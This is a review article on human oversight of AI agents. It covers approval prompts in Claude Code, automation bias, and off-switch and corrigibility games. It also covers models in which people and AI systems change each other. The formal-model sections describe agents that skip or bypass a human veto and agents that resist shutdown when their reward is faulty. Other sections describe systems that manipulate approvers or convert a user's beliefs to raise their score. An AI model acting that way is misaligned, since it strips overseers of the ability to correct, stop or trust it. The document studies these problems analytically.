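# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous AI agents: misalignment risk, deference and co-adaptation

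## What keeping a human in the loop means, and the dispute about it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, with software that lets the model search the web, edit files, send messages or run commands. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent takes the action itself, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions it may take without a person's approval.

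A common answer is to keep a human in the loop, which means the system cannot complete certain steps until a person has decided or approved. The idea is much older than language models, and by the early 1980s psychologists were studying the people who supervise automatic industrial plants and aircraft. Some of their findings are discouraging. People now disagree about whether a person's approval makes an agent safer or mostly slows it down while everybody assumes that someone is checking.

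### One task under four arrangements

Programmers keep parallel versions of their code, called branches, some on their own machines and some on a server their team shares. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, worked out a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

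At the low end of the scale, the AI is a tool. It lists the old branches, and the programmer types each deletion. With a human in the loop, the agent writes the delete command and shows it to the programmer, who has to approve it before it runs. Claude Code at first worked this way by default, asking before it ran commands or changed files. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading the command won't see that it refers to the shared server.

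A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can interrupt it. Here the delete command runs as soon as the agent issues it, though the programmer may notice it and stop the agent's next action. That is good enough for edits to a file whose earlier versions the team keeps, but not for a deletion that nobody can undo.

An autonomous agent acts without a person approving its individual actions, though software checks or later review may remain. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt. With that setting on, the programmer might not learn of the deletion until a colleague asks where a branch went. An intermediate setting, auto mode, uses a second model to read the user's messages and the agent's commands and block commands that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive.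 After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the person back. Because a single session can include actions taken with and without human approval, "autonomous" describes a particular action better than it describes a product.

Researchers have built several scales of autonomy that don't all measure the same thing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, sorts them by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It treats autonomy as a developer's choice rather than an automatic result of capability, so a very capable agent can still be designed to consult the user often.

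*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses a path through the program, then which tools to use and with what inputs, then whether to continue for another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The ranking has no obvious place for an agent that writes new code and then waits for a person's approval, as Claude Code did by default.

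### The run-time loop and the training loop

The approval prompt is part of the run-time loop, in which an agent proposes or takes an action and a person approves, corrects or stops it. People also affect agents through the slower training loop, in which their ratings, approvals and behaviour become data for training the next version of the system.

The same approval can count in both the run-time loop and the training loop. If the programmer approves the deletion without reading it, the run-time loop has failed once, and one team has lost some branches. If the developer then trains on approvals, this one also counts as evidence that deleting shared branches was a good interpretation of the request, which makes the next version slightly more inclined to do it for every user.

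Human feedback can train AI systems to do the wrong thing even when the people giving it are paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The evaluators could only reward what looked correct to them. Some training objectives also create an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour includes changing what people want or believe. A system trained on such an objective could raise its score by making its overseers easier to please.

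Over months, the two loops affect each other. The programmer learns which requests are usually harmless and reads those less closely, while the developer adjusts the agent to what programmers accept. This mutual adjustment between a person and a system is called co-adaptation. It can help, since the programmer may learn where the agent tends to make mistakes. But it makes a rising approval rate hard to interpret, because a better agent and a more tired programmer would both raise it.

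### Mistakes, misalignment and loss of control

Anthropic lists four possible causes of an unwanted deletion. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it came across. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is a private test copy. An outsider may have hijacked it by planting instructions in a web page or file it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

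A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users or developers intend, rather than just making a mistake, though the distinction isn't always clear. Bengio and colleagues count any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, which arguably includes an overeager agent, whereas Anthropic reserves the term for an agent with its own goal.

The person at the approval prompt should refuse the deletion whether the agent is mistaken or misaligned, but the cause greatly affects how hard it is to see that refusing is right. When an agent has mistaken the shared server for a private one, nothing conceals the error, and a careful reader can spot it in the command. A misaligned agent might describe the deletion in whatever way gets it approved, and human approvers normally read the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed auto mode to hide those explanations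 from the model that approves the agent's actions, so that the agent cannot use them to talk that model into a bad decision.

The most serious worry is that people lose control of AI systems altogether, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In active loss of control, a system undermines the people who direct it, for instance by disabling their monitoring, concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the active kind: the system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a propensity to use them, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach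 and what it has permission to do.

An approval prompt limits an agent's permissions, so it bears on that last condition. It works only while the person answering it is still making the decisions. Someone who approves everything has already lost control in the passive sense, and the prompt then doesn't protect against active loss of control either.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people end up supervising machines. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The irony is that these tasks are hard, and automation makes people worse at them.

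Research on vigilance has found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner when something breaks and the job calls for more skill than usual. The loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task after AI has done it for some time is now called deskilling. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. People who controlled a process by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no such time.

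Bainbridge's more basic objection is that a person cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners installed it to make those decisions better and faster than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

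Coding agents don't fit this picture exactly. The operators in Bainbridge's account watched instruments on which nothing happened, while a programmer with a busy agent may face one request after another. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows. Users of Claude Code do approve nearly all of them. Bainbridge described a related problem. Managers made operators keep a written log so that they would look at the instruments, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

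Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It is more a failure of judgement than of attention. An attentive programmer can notice that a branch contains last week's work and still let the agent delete it, thinking that the agent probably knows what it is doing. Both kinds of failure result in deference, which means accepting a system's output or proposed action without judging it independently. If the agent is right much more often than the person, deferring will give better results on average, but the person will no longer be acting as a second check.

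### Who wants a person in the loop, and who doesn't

Some researchers would rather avoid autonomous agents altogether. In 2023 a group working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, proposed an approach called cyborgism. They wanted to use raw language models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. A raw model has no settled goal and will continue a text in many different directions. A tool would show these continuations as a branching tree, and a person would follow the promising ones and cut the rest. Only the person would steer the system. At the least, the group hoped for augmentation, where a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Their more ambitious hope was for synergy, where the two together perform better than either does alone.

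Readers of the proposal doubted that the person would keep steering. The model writes every continuation the person chooses from, so it has done some of the steering before the person chooses. One critic thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person in such a pair is still in control. The proposers also worried that because a record of the person's choices is good training data for automating the person, there would be a strong temptation to use it that way.

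Keeping a human in the loop also limits how fast a job can be done. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, if a machine can take over a share *p* of a job and do it instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). With half the work delegated the limit is 2, and with nine tenths it is 10. As the machine's share approaches the whole, the person's small remaining share limits the speed of the entire job, and the gain in speed from removing it keeps growing.

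Two position papers from 2025 oppose full autonomy more strongly, though they use nearly the same words to oppose different things. Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints fixed in advance. They examined how benefits and risks change for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust, as an agent gains autonomy. Some benefits, such as efficiency, grow along with the risks, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and favour semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

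Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a three-level scale on which a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops objectives of its own. They object to systems on the third level that lack responsible human oversight. An agent that writes its own script to delete branches would trouble Mitchell and colleagues, but Adewumi and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous as long as it was doing the programmer's task.

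Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments for human oversight, ranging from existential risk to job losses. One is that people increasingly trust AI blindly, accepting its decisions without examining them. But this also counts against oversight, because human overseers have the same habit. The researchers don't explain how to break it, since they leave the form of oversight to developers and others in each field. They also collect 15 pieces of evidence of misaligned values and other risks in AI systems. This evidence is a reason to want a check on AI, but it doesn't show that a human check works.

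The most persuasive argument in either paper for keeping a person in the loop is a historical case. In 1980, according to Mitchell and colleagues, computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered that the alarm was false only by comparing different warning systems. Those people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, which a programmer reviewing dozens of requests in an afternoon seldom has.

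The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop these systems, and that overseers stay aware of automation bias. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

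One of the two main arguments against the human check is that people are too slow and inattentive to add much safety. Anthropic has moved some way towards this view. In its article on building auto mode, it conceded that the automated check was arguably a step back for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The company sells the agent and has an interest in letting it run without interruption, so the comparison needs outside confirmation. The two statements are compatible if few users review carefully, and researchers can measure how many do.

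Adewumi and colleagues also address the broader complaint that people are a bottleneck to progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and leave them with a sense of lost value. That may be true, but this point about dignity doesn't show that the slow human check catches anything.

The other argument is that the human check will be unnecessary if developers build AI that is friendly to humanity from the start, because there will be no misaligned actions to stop. Adewumi and colleagues reply that most developers are already trying to do this, and that the usual method, training on human feedback, produces some kinds of misalignment, such as flattery and reward hacking (scoring well in a way nobody intended).

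John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, replies differently. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he grants the premise that the most powerful systems basically do what people intend, but still finds parts of that future unsettling. AI that outperformed people at practically every job would decide faster and would not need to be paid or motivated. Companies would have strong economic reasons to let it run them, and armies and governments might do the same, a passive loss of control that would not require misalignment.

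Schulman's remedy, which he calls a leash, would require the AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing somebody. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay". The AI might need to teach them the background first, and even quiz them to check that they understood it.

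He himself calls the idea deeply flawed. He says there would be constant pressure to drop the leash because it slows things down, and that regulators might go too far the other way and forbid AI to do things it ought to do. He compares this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. The design has two further problems. The model itself enforces the leash, so the leash offers little protection if the model is misaligned. The system seeking approval would also teach the lesson and set the quiz, which gives it considerable influence over the person deciding.

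These positions rest on different guesses about how people behave, and the answers to two questions would distinguish between them. The first is whether the person stops misaligned actions. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions or wrong outputs that an overseer stops, measures this. An overseer who refused every request would have a perfect catch rate, so the harmless work they block has to count as well. The second question is whether the person still judges independently after months of working with a system that has been adjusting to them.

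## Formal models of when a human veto helps

A human veto is worth having only if the person catches enough harmful actions. How many is enough depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much damage its mistakes do and how much good work the person blocks. Researchers have studied this with small mathematical games between one person and one machine, though they built the games mainly to find out whether the agent has any reason to let the person decide.

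An agent may have no reason to let people switch it off. It usually can't reach its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called the kind of agent they would prefer "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four requirements from their work. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and stays correctable as it develops. The games mostly concern the first requirement.

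### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one move by an agent and one by a person. The agent has a single action in mind, which is worth *U* to the person. It aims for the best result for the person but doesn't know *U*, only a probability for each possible value. For the coding agent with the old branches, *U* would be positive if the team had finished with them and negative if somebody still needed one.

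The agent moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the person to decide. The person, who knows *U*, then either lets the action go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Without the person, the agent can do no better than compare averages. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and stopping is worth 0. A person who knows *U* and always chooses well can do better, because that person decides case by case, letting the action through when *U* is positive and stopping it when *U* is negative. The result in each case is the larger of *U* and 0, so deferring is worth

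E[max(*U*, 0)].

The larger of *U* and 0 is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or stopping. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good.

The advantage of deferring disappears when the agent is certain of *U*. If it knows that *U* is 10, it also knows that a perfect judge will approve, so deferring yields the same 10 as acting. Any chance of a mistaken refusal makes deferring worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent with no doubt about *U* has reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

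The paper compares its result to the theorem that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. A human's refusal is useful to the agent because it is evidence that the action was bad. A lightning strike that switched the agent off would provide no such evidence, so the agent would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

### What a fallible person's veto is worth

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A human who judges perfectly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The veto adds 6, which is the average loss it prevents.

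Now let the person make mistakes. Let *c* be the person's catch rate and *f* the probability that the person wrongly vetoes a good action. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *f* and a bad one with probability 1 − *c*, so deferring is worth

7(1 − *f*) − 6(1 − *c*) = 1 + 6*c* − 7*f*.

Since acting is worth 1, the veto helps only if 6*c* is greater than 7*f*. The general formula behind this sum comes from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who treated a fallible person as someone who picks the worse of the two options with some probability. That probability can differ between good and bad actions. (Their theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the last line of the proof is right.)

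| Who answers the request | *c* | *f* | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| A careful reviewer | 0.9 | 0.03 | 6.19 |
| An inattentive reviewer | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone who refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.03 for *f* is an assumption about a reviewer who seldom blocks good work, whereas experiments can measure *c*. With that *f*, the veto helps once *c* passes 0.035, so even the inattentive reviewer adds 0.63. But that reviewer still lets through 86% of the bad actions, and the average loss from them falls only from 6 to 5.16. The coin tosser catches far more bad actions but makes the overall result worse, because the refusals are unrelated to whether the action is bad.

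The low bar also depends on the agent being wrong 30% of the time. Suppose a better agent proposes a bad action once in a hundred times, with the same stakes. Catching every bad action would save 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 on average, but wrongly vetoing 3% of the good ones would lose 0.99 × 10 × 0.03, or about 0.3, so no catch rate would make the veto worthwhile. If the rare bad action did damage of 1,000, catching it would save up to 10 on average, and the veto would be worthwhile once the catch rate *c* passed about 0.03. So the better an agent gets, the stronger the case for asking a human only about actions that could do serious damage.

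### When the agent trusts itself more than the person

An agent that wants the best for the person can make the same calculation and will sometimes conclude that it should not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

They modelled a less extreme case, a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake and fewer when a lot is. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

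Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow the real value of the action. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person's corrections came at random. When the agent is confident and the person is erratic, the first term is small, so the agent acts without deferring to the person.

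Even a small chance of error can make asking a human worse than acting without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's beliefs about what the hotel is worth to Alice are spread evenly from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking an Alice who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more. If the answer Rob receives is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears it, or because Alice is lying or self-deceived about the hotel.

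Neth also separates deferring from learning. An agent that could hear the answer and still choose for itself would never expect listening to make it worse off, provided that it reasons in the standard way and listening takes no resources. With an error rate of 2%, however, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice answered, even though an observer would see it asking for permission.

This undercuts the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from having to write down human preferences exactly. An agent unsure of those preferences was supposed to let people correct it. But when people make mistakes, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, meaning its starting beliefs about what people want. An agent with a strange prior will attribute a correct refusal to human error. Neth thinks the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right goal, which seems a fair objection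 to any claim that the game guarantees deference.

Designers could try to encourage the agent to defer by making it less sure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted did have a stronger reason to wait for the person, but it produced less value. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

An agent may also have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer, once it has learned everything it can about a person's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. It would be harmless if the agent had learned the preferences correctly, but it is a concern if the agent is certain and wrong. For example, if the agent is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it can explain the request as a bias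 against admitting that you like a plain flavor.

These models all assume an agent that calculates expected values and picks the option with the highest. Neth accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorems show when an agent that follows this rule would have reason to defer, but they don't predict what a language model will do.

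### When the agent and the person see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. But a programmer who approves a command often knows less about the code than the agent, which may have just read all of it, and more about what the team needs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side its own partial view and kept the other conditions as favourable as possible, with a rational person, shared goals and no penalty for asking.

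Their main example is about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has a piece of deletion code that works on one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
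|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. Approving is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person approves. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. Running the version 1.0 code without asking loses at most 1, and the agent still asks about the dangerous combination, worth −5, which the person refuses. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even when the agent shares the person's aims and the person never reasons badly, the agent does best by sometimes bypassing the veto.

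Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two kinds of code, the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the agent to ask every time, which has a value of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other, and the value rises to 4/3. The person can use the extra digit to pick out the one disastrous case among the requests. The code can then run in all the other cases, but only if the agent stops asking about the first kind.

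Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, there is no such rule. Letting the agent send a short message before it decides can also make it defer less often, but if it can report everything it has seen, it can again always defer without loss. This supports showing an approver what the agent found as well as the command, as long as the agent reports honestly.

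The person ends up better off in these examples, so less deference is not a failure. But Garber and colleagues warn that a model's payoffs may leave out part of what people care about. If people also want to be consulted, or if the payoffs are wrong, the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one they would choose.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) presents the newest of these models, which includes a penalty for using the human's attention, and shows how a useful warning can go unsent. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket that the floor operator can't see. The grab is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3, so the grab appears to be worth 0.7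 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and an operator who relies on that estimate will approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects approval whether it asks or not, so it makes the grab without asking and the load falls.

If the operator understands a request as a sign that something is wrong, the request replaces the operator's own estimate of the danger. The robot still doesn't know whether this operator cares enough about safety to stop the grab, but asking is now worthwhile if the probability of that is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. An agent that asks before every command makes its requests uninformative, since its request to delete a shared branch looks like all the others.

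### One decision, free attention and stable preferences

The basic game also ends after a single decision. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) extended it to 100 rounds and gave the agent two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The agent proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey if no rounds were left, but with 99 left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose the other action in the next round. A simple fix is to let the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". An order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying either, so the agent has no reason to resist it.

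The other problems Freedman and Gleave raise are harder to fix. People judge long, complicated plans badly, so an agent has more reason to discount their answers as plans get longer. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each step easier to judge but requires more requests. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. When a model includes a penalty for using the person's attention, the best agent sometimes takes an uncertain action without asking.

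In the worked example, the inattentive reviewer's veto was worth 0.63 more than no veto, so the agent should act alone if reading the request takes attention worth more than that. The careful reviewer's veto justifies spending up to 5.19 in attention, though careful reading presumably takes more of it. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, whereas approval fatigue would lower it as requests accumulate. Each extra request would then make the person a little worse at judging all the others.

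*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers a more hopeful result for repeated interaction. It proves that under certain shared incentives, added autonomy that benefits the agent cannot hurt the person.

In these games, the person's preferences also stay fixed while the agent makes its proposal. Real proposals can change what people want, and Neth notes that Rob might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy. An agent that persuaded the person to like the −20 outcome would get approval and a high score, and the off switch would not protect the person.

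### An agent with a fixed wrong goal

The assumption that matters most for misalignment is that the agent shares the person's goals and is unsure only about the details. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes this assumption false. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the family of games that includes the Off-Switch Game. Carey's agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one case out of ten, a wrong sign in the agent's reward function makes the −50 outcome look like a large gain.

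The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The fault and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other case is worth more than +2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the agent treats orders as evidence about which outcome the person prefers, and its faulty reward function scores the risky action higher either way.

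A hard-coded stop, which forces the agent to shut down on command whatever it calculates, does help. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty agent can find a path that avoids the point where the stop works. Carey tried rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large reward made even the sound agent switch itself off. A reward that exactly matched what the agent expected to lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the button carried some penalty, and failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial gain.

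Carey argues more broadly that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong. The Off-Switch Game's theorems don't cover that case, because they require an agent whose starting beliefs and reward function contain no errors.

Later results suggest that the difficulty extends beyond Carey's example. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved that an agent which meets a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, even if it has to sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can secure all five of its corrigibility criteria across a broad class of problems in which the agent can shut itself down or rewrite its own reward. It proposes ranking several rewards in strict order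 of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions. That might work, but someone still has to specify the safety rewards correctly.

If the agent in the worked example had a fixed wrong goal, it might get 5 points for the action whether the action was good or bad for the person. Deferring would earn it an average of 5 times the probability of approval. That is never more than 5, so the agent gains nothing by asking and expects to lose points whenever the person might refuse. The veto still benefits the person whenever 6*c* exceeds 7*f*, but only if software outside the agent forces it to ask, as a permission prompt does. In that case *c* no longer depends on the person alone, because an agent that scores from every approval has a reason to make bad actions look good.

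## Formal models of how people and AI systems change each other

The off-switch games hold the person's catch rate and preferences fixed. Models of co-adaptation drop this assumption and let the system's output change the person, whose response then changes the system.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a general model of this mutual influence. Each user has an internal state, such as tastes or attention, which the system's outputs alter. The system has its own internal state, such as an estimate of those tastes, which the user's behaviour alters. In their smallest example, a bored viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If every video has quality 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If every video has quality 2, attention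 settles at 4 and watch time at 8. A designer who assumed attention was fixed would expect doubling the quality to double watch time, but watch time quadruples.

Few researchers have modelled the whole loop in which people and AI systems change each other. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and video platforms, and found only a handful of studies that modelled the whole loop. One of these studies simulated software that predicts where crime will happen. Police go where the software predicts the most crime and find more of it there because they are looking there. Their reports then become the software's next training data. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical one.

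Testing such a model against reality would require a record of what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the developer then retrained the system. Platforms own most of this data and rarely publish it, so the models below are mostly theoretical, though a few experiments test single parts of them.

### When the system can change what a person wants

Most alignment methods assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action by how much the person would want it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models the reward function as dependent on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. The system's actions can change that state.

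Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown one at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

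Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. They call the way a person's reward function would change under that inactive system its natural reward evolution. A system influences the person if it makes their reward function change differently. An objective creates an influence incentive if a system can't get the best score on it without influencing the person. The sum of Bob's scores is one such objective.

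Influence isn't bad in itself under these definitions. A good tutor also changes what a pupil wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so a designer cannot always tell good influence from bad by the mathematics alone.

They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What goes wrong |
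|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converting Bob pays off from the third step |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once, because his original objection no longer counts |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | It locks in early views and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help the person do better than that, and can still change them |
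| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but only plans without influence are allowed | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no later steps considered | It permits quick tricks such as clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer picks as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system can still push the person away from that version |
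| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |

An AI system that scores everything by a person's initial wishes can still change the person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, which he then finds he hates. It will keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new standards, because it counts only his original wishes. ParetoUD avoids this by giving every version of the person a veto. But Bob the believer and Bob the sceptic disagree about every conspiracy theory, so the system can never show him one, and in other settings it may never be able to act at all.

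Final reward matters most for agents that learn from approval. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles optimizing final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. By then the response may have changed how they judge, through flattery, a confident tone or leaving something out. Similarly, when a programmer approves a deletion after reading the agent's explanation, the explanation may have changed their judgment, and the training data won't include any objection they would have had beforehand.

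Making the system look less far ahead removes some influence incentives and creates others. Converting Bob isn't worthwhile over one or two steps. But clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust only later, so a short-sighted system will use it and a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues also studied a simple class of cases in which the person can change once and never change back. They proved that if the changed person gives higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, real-time reward always creates an influence incentive over a long enough period.

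The examples are tiny, and they show only that each objective can fail, not how often a deployed system would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function the person might come to have, which strengthens the negative result because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences. The comparison with a system that does nothing is weaker, because "doing nothing" is hard to define for software that somebody already uses every day.

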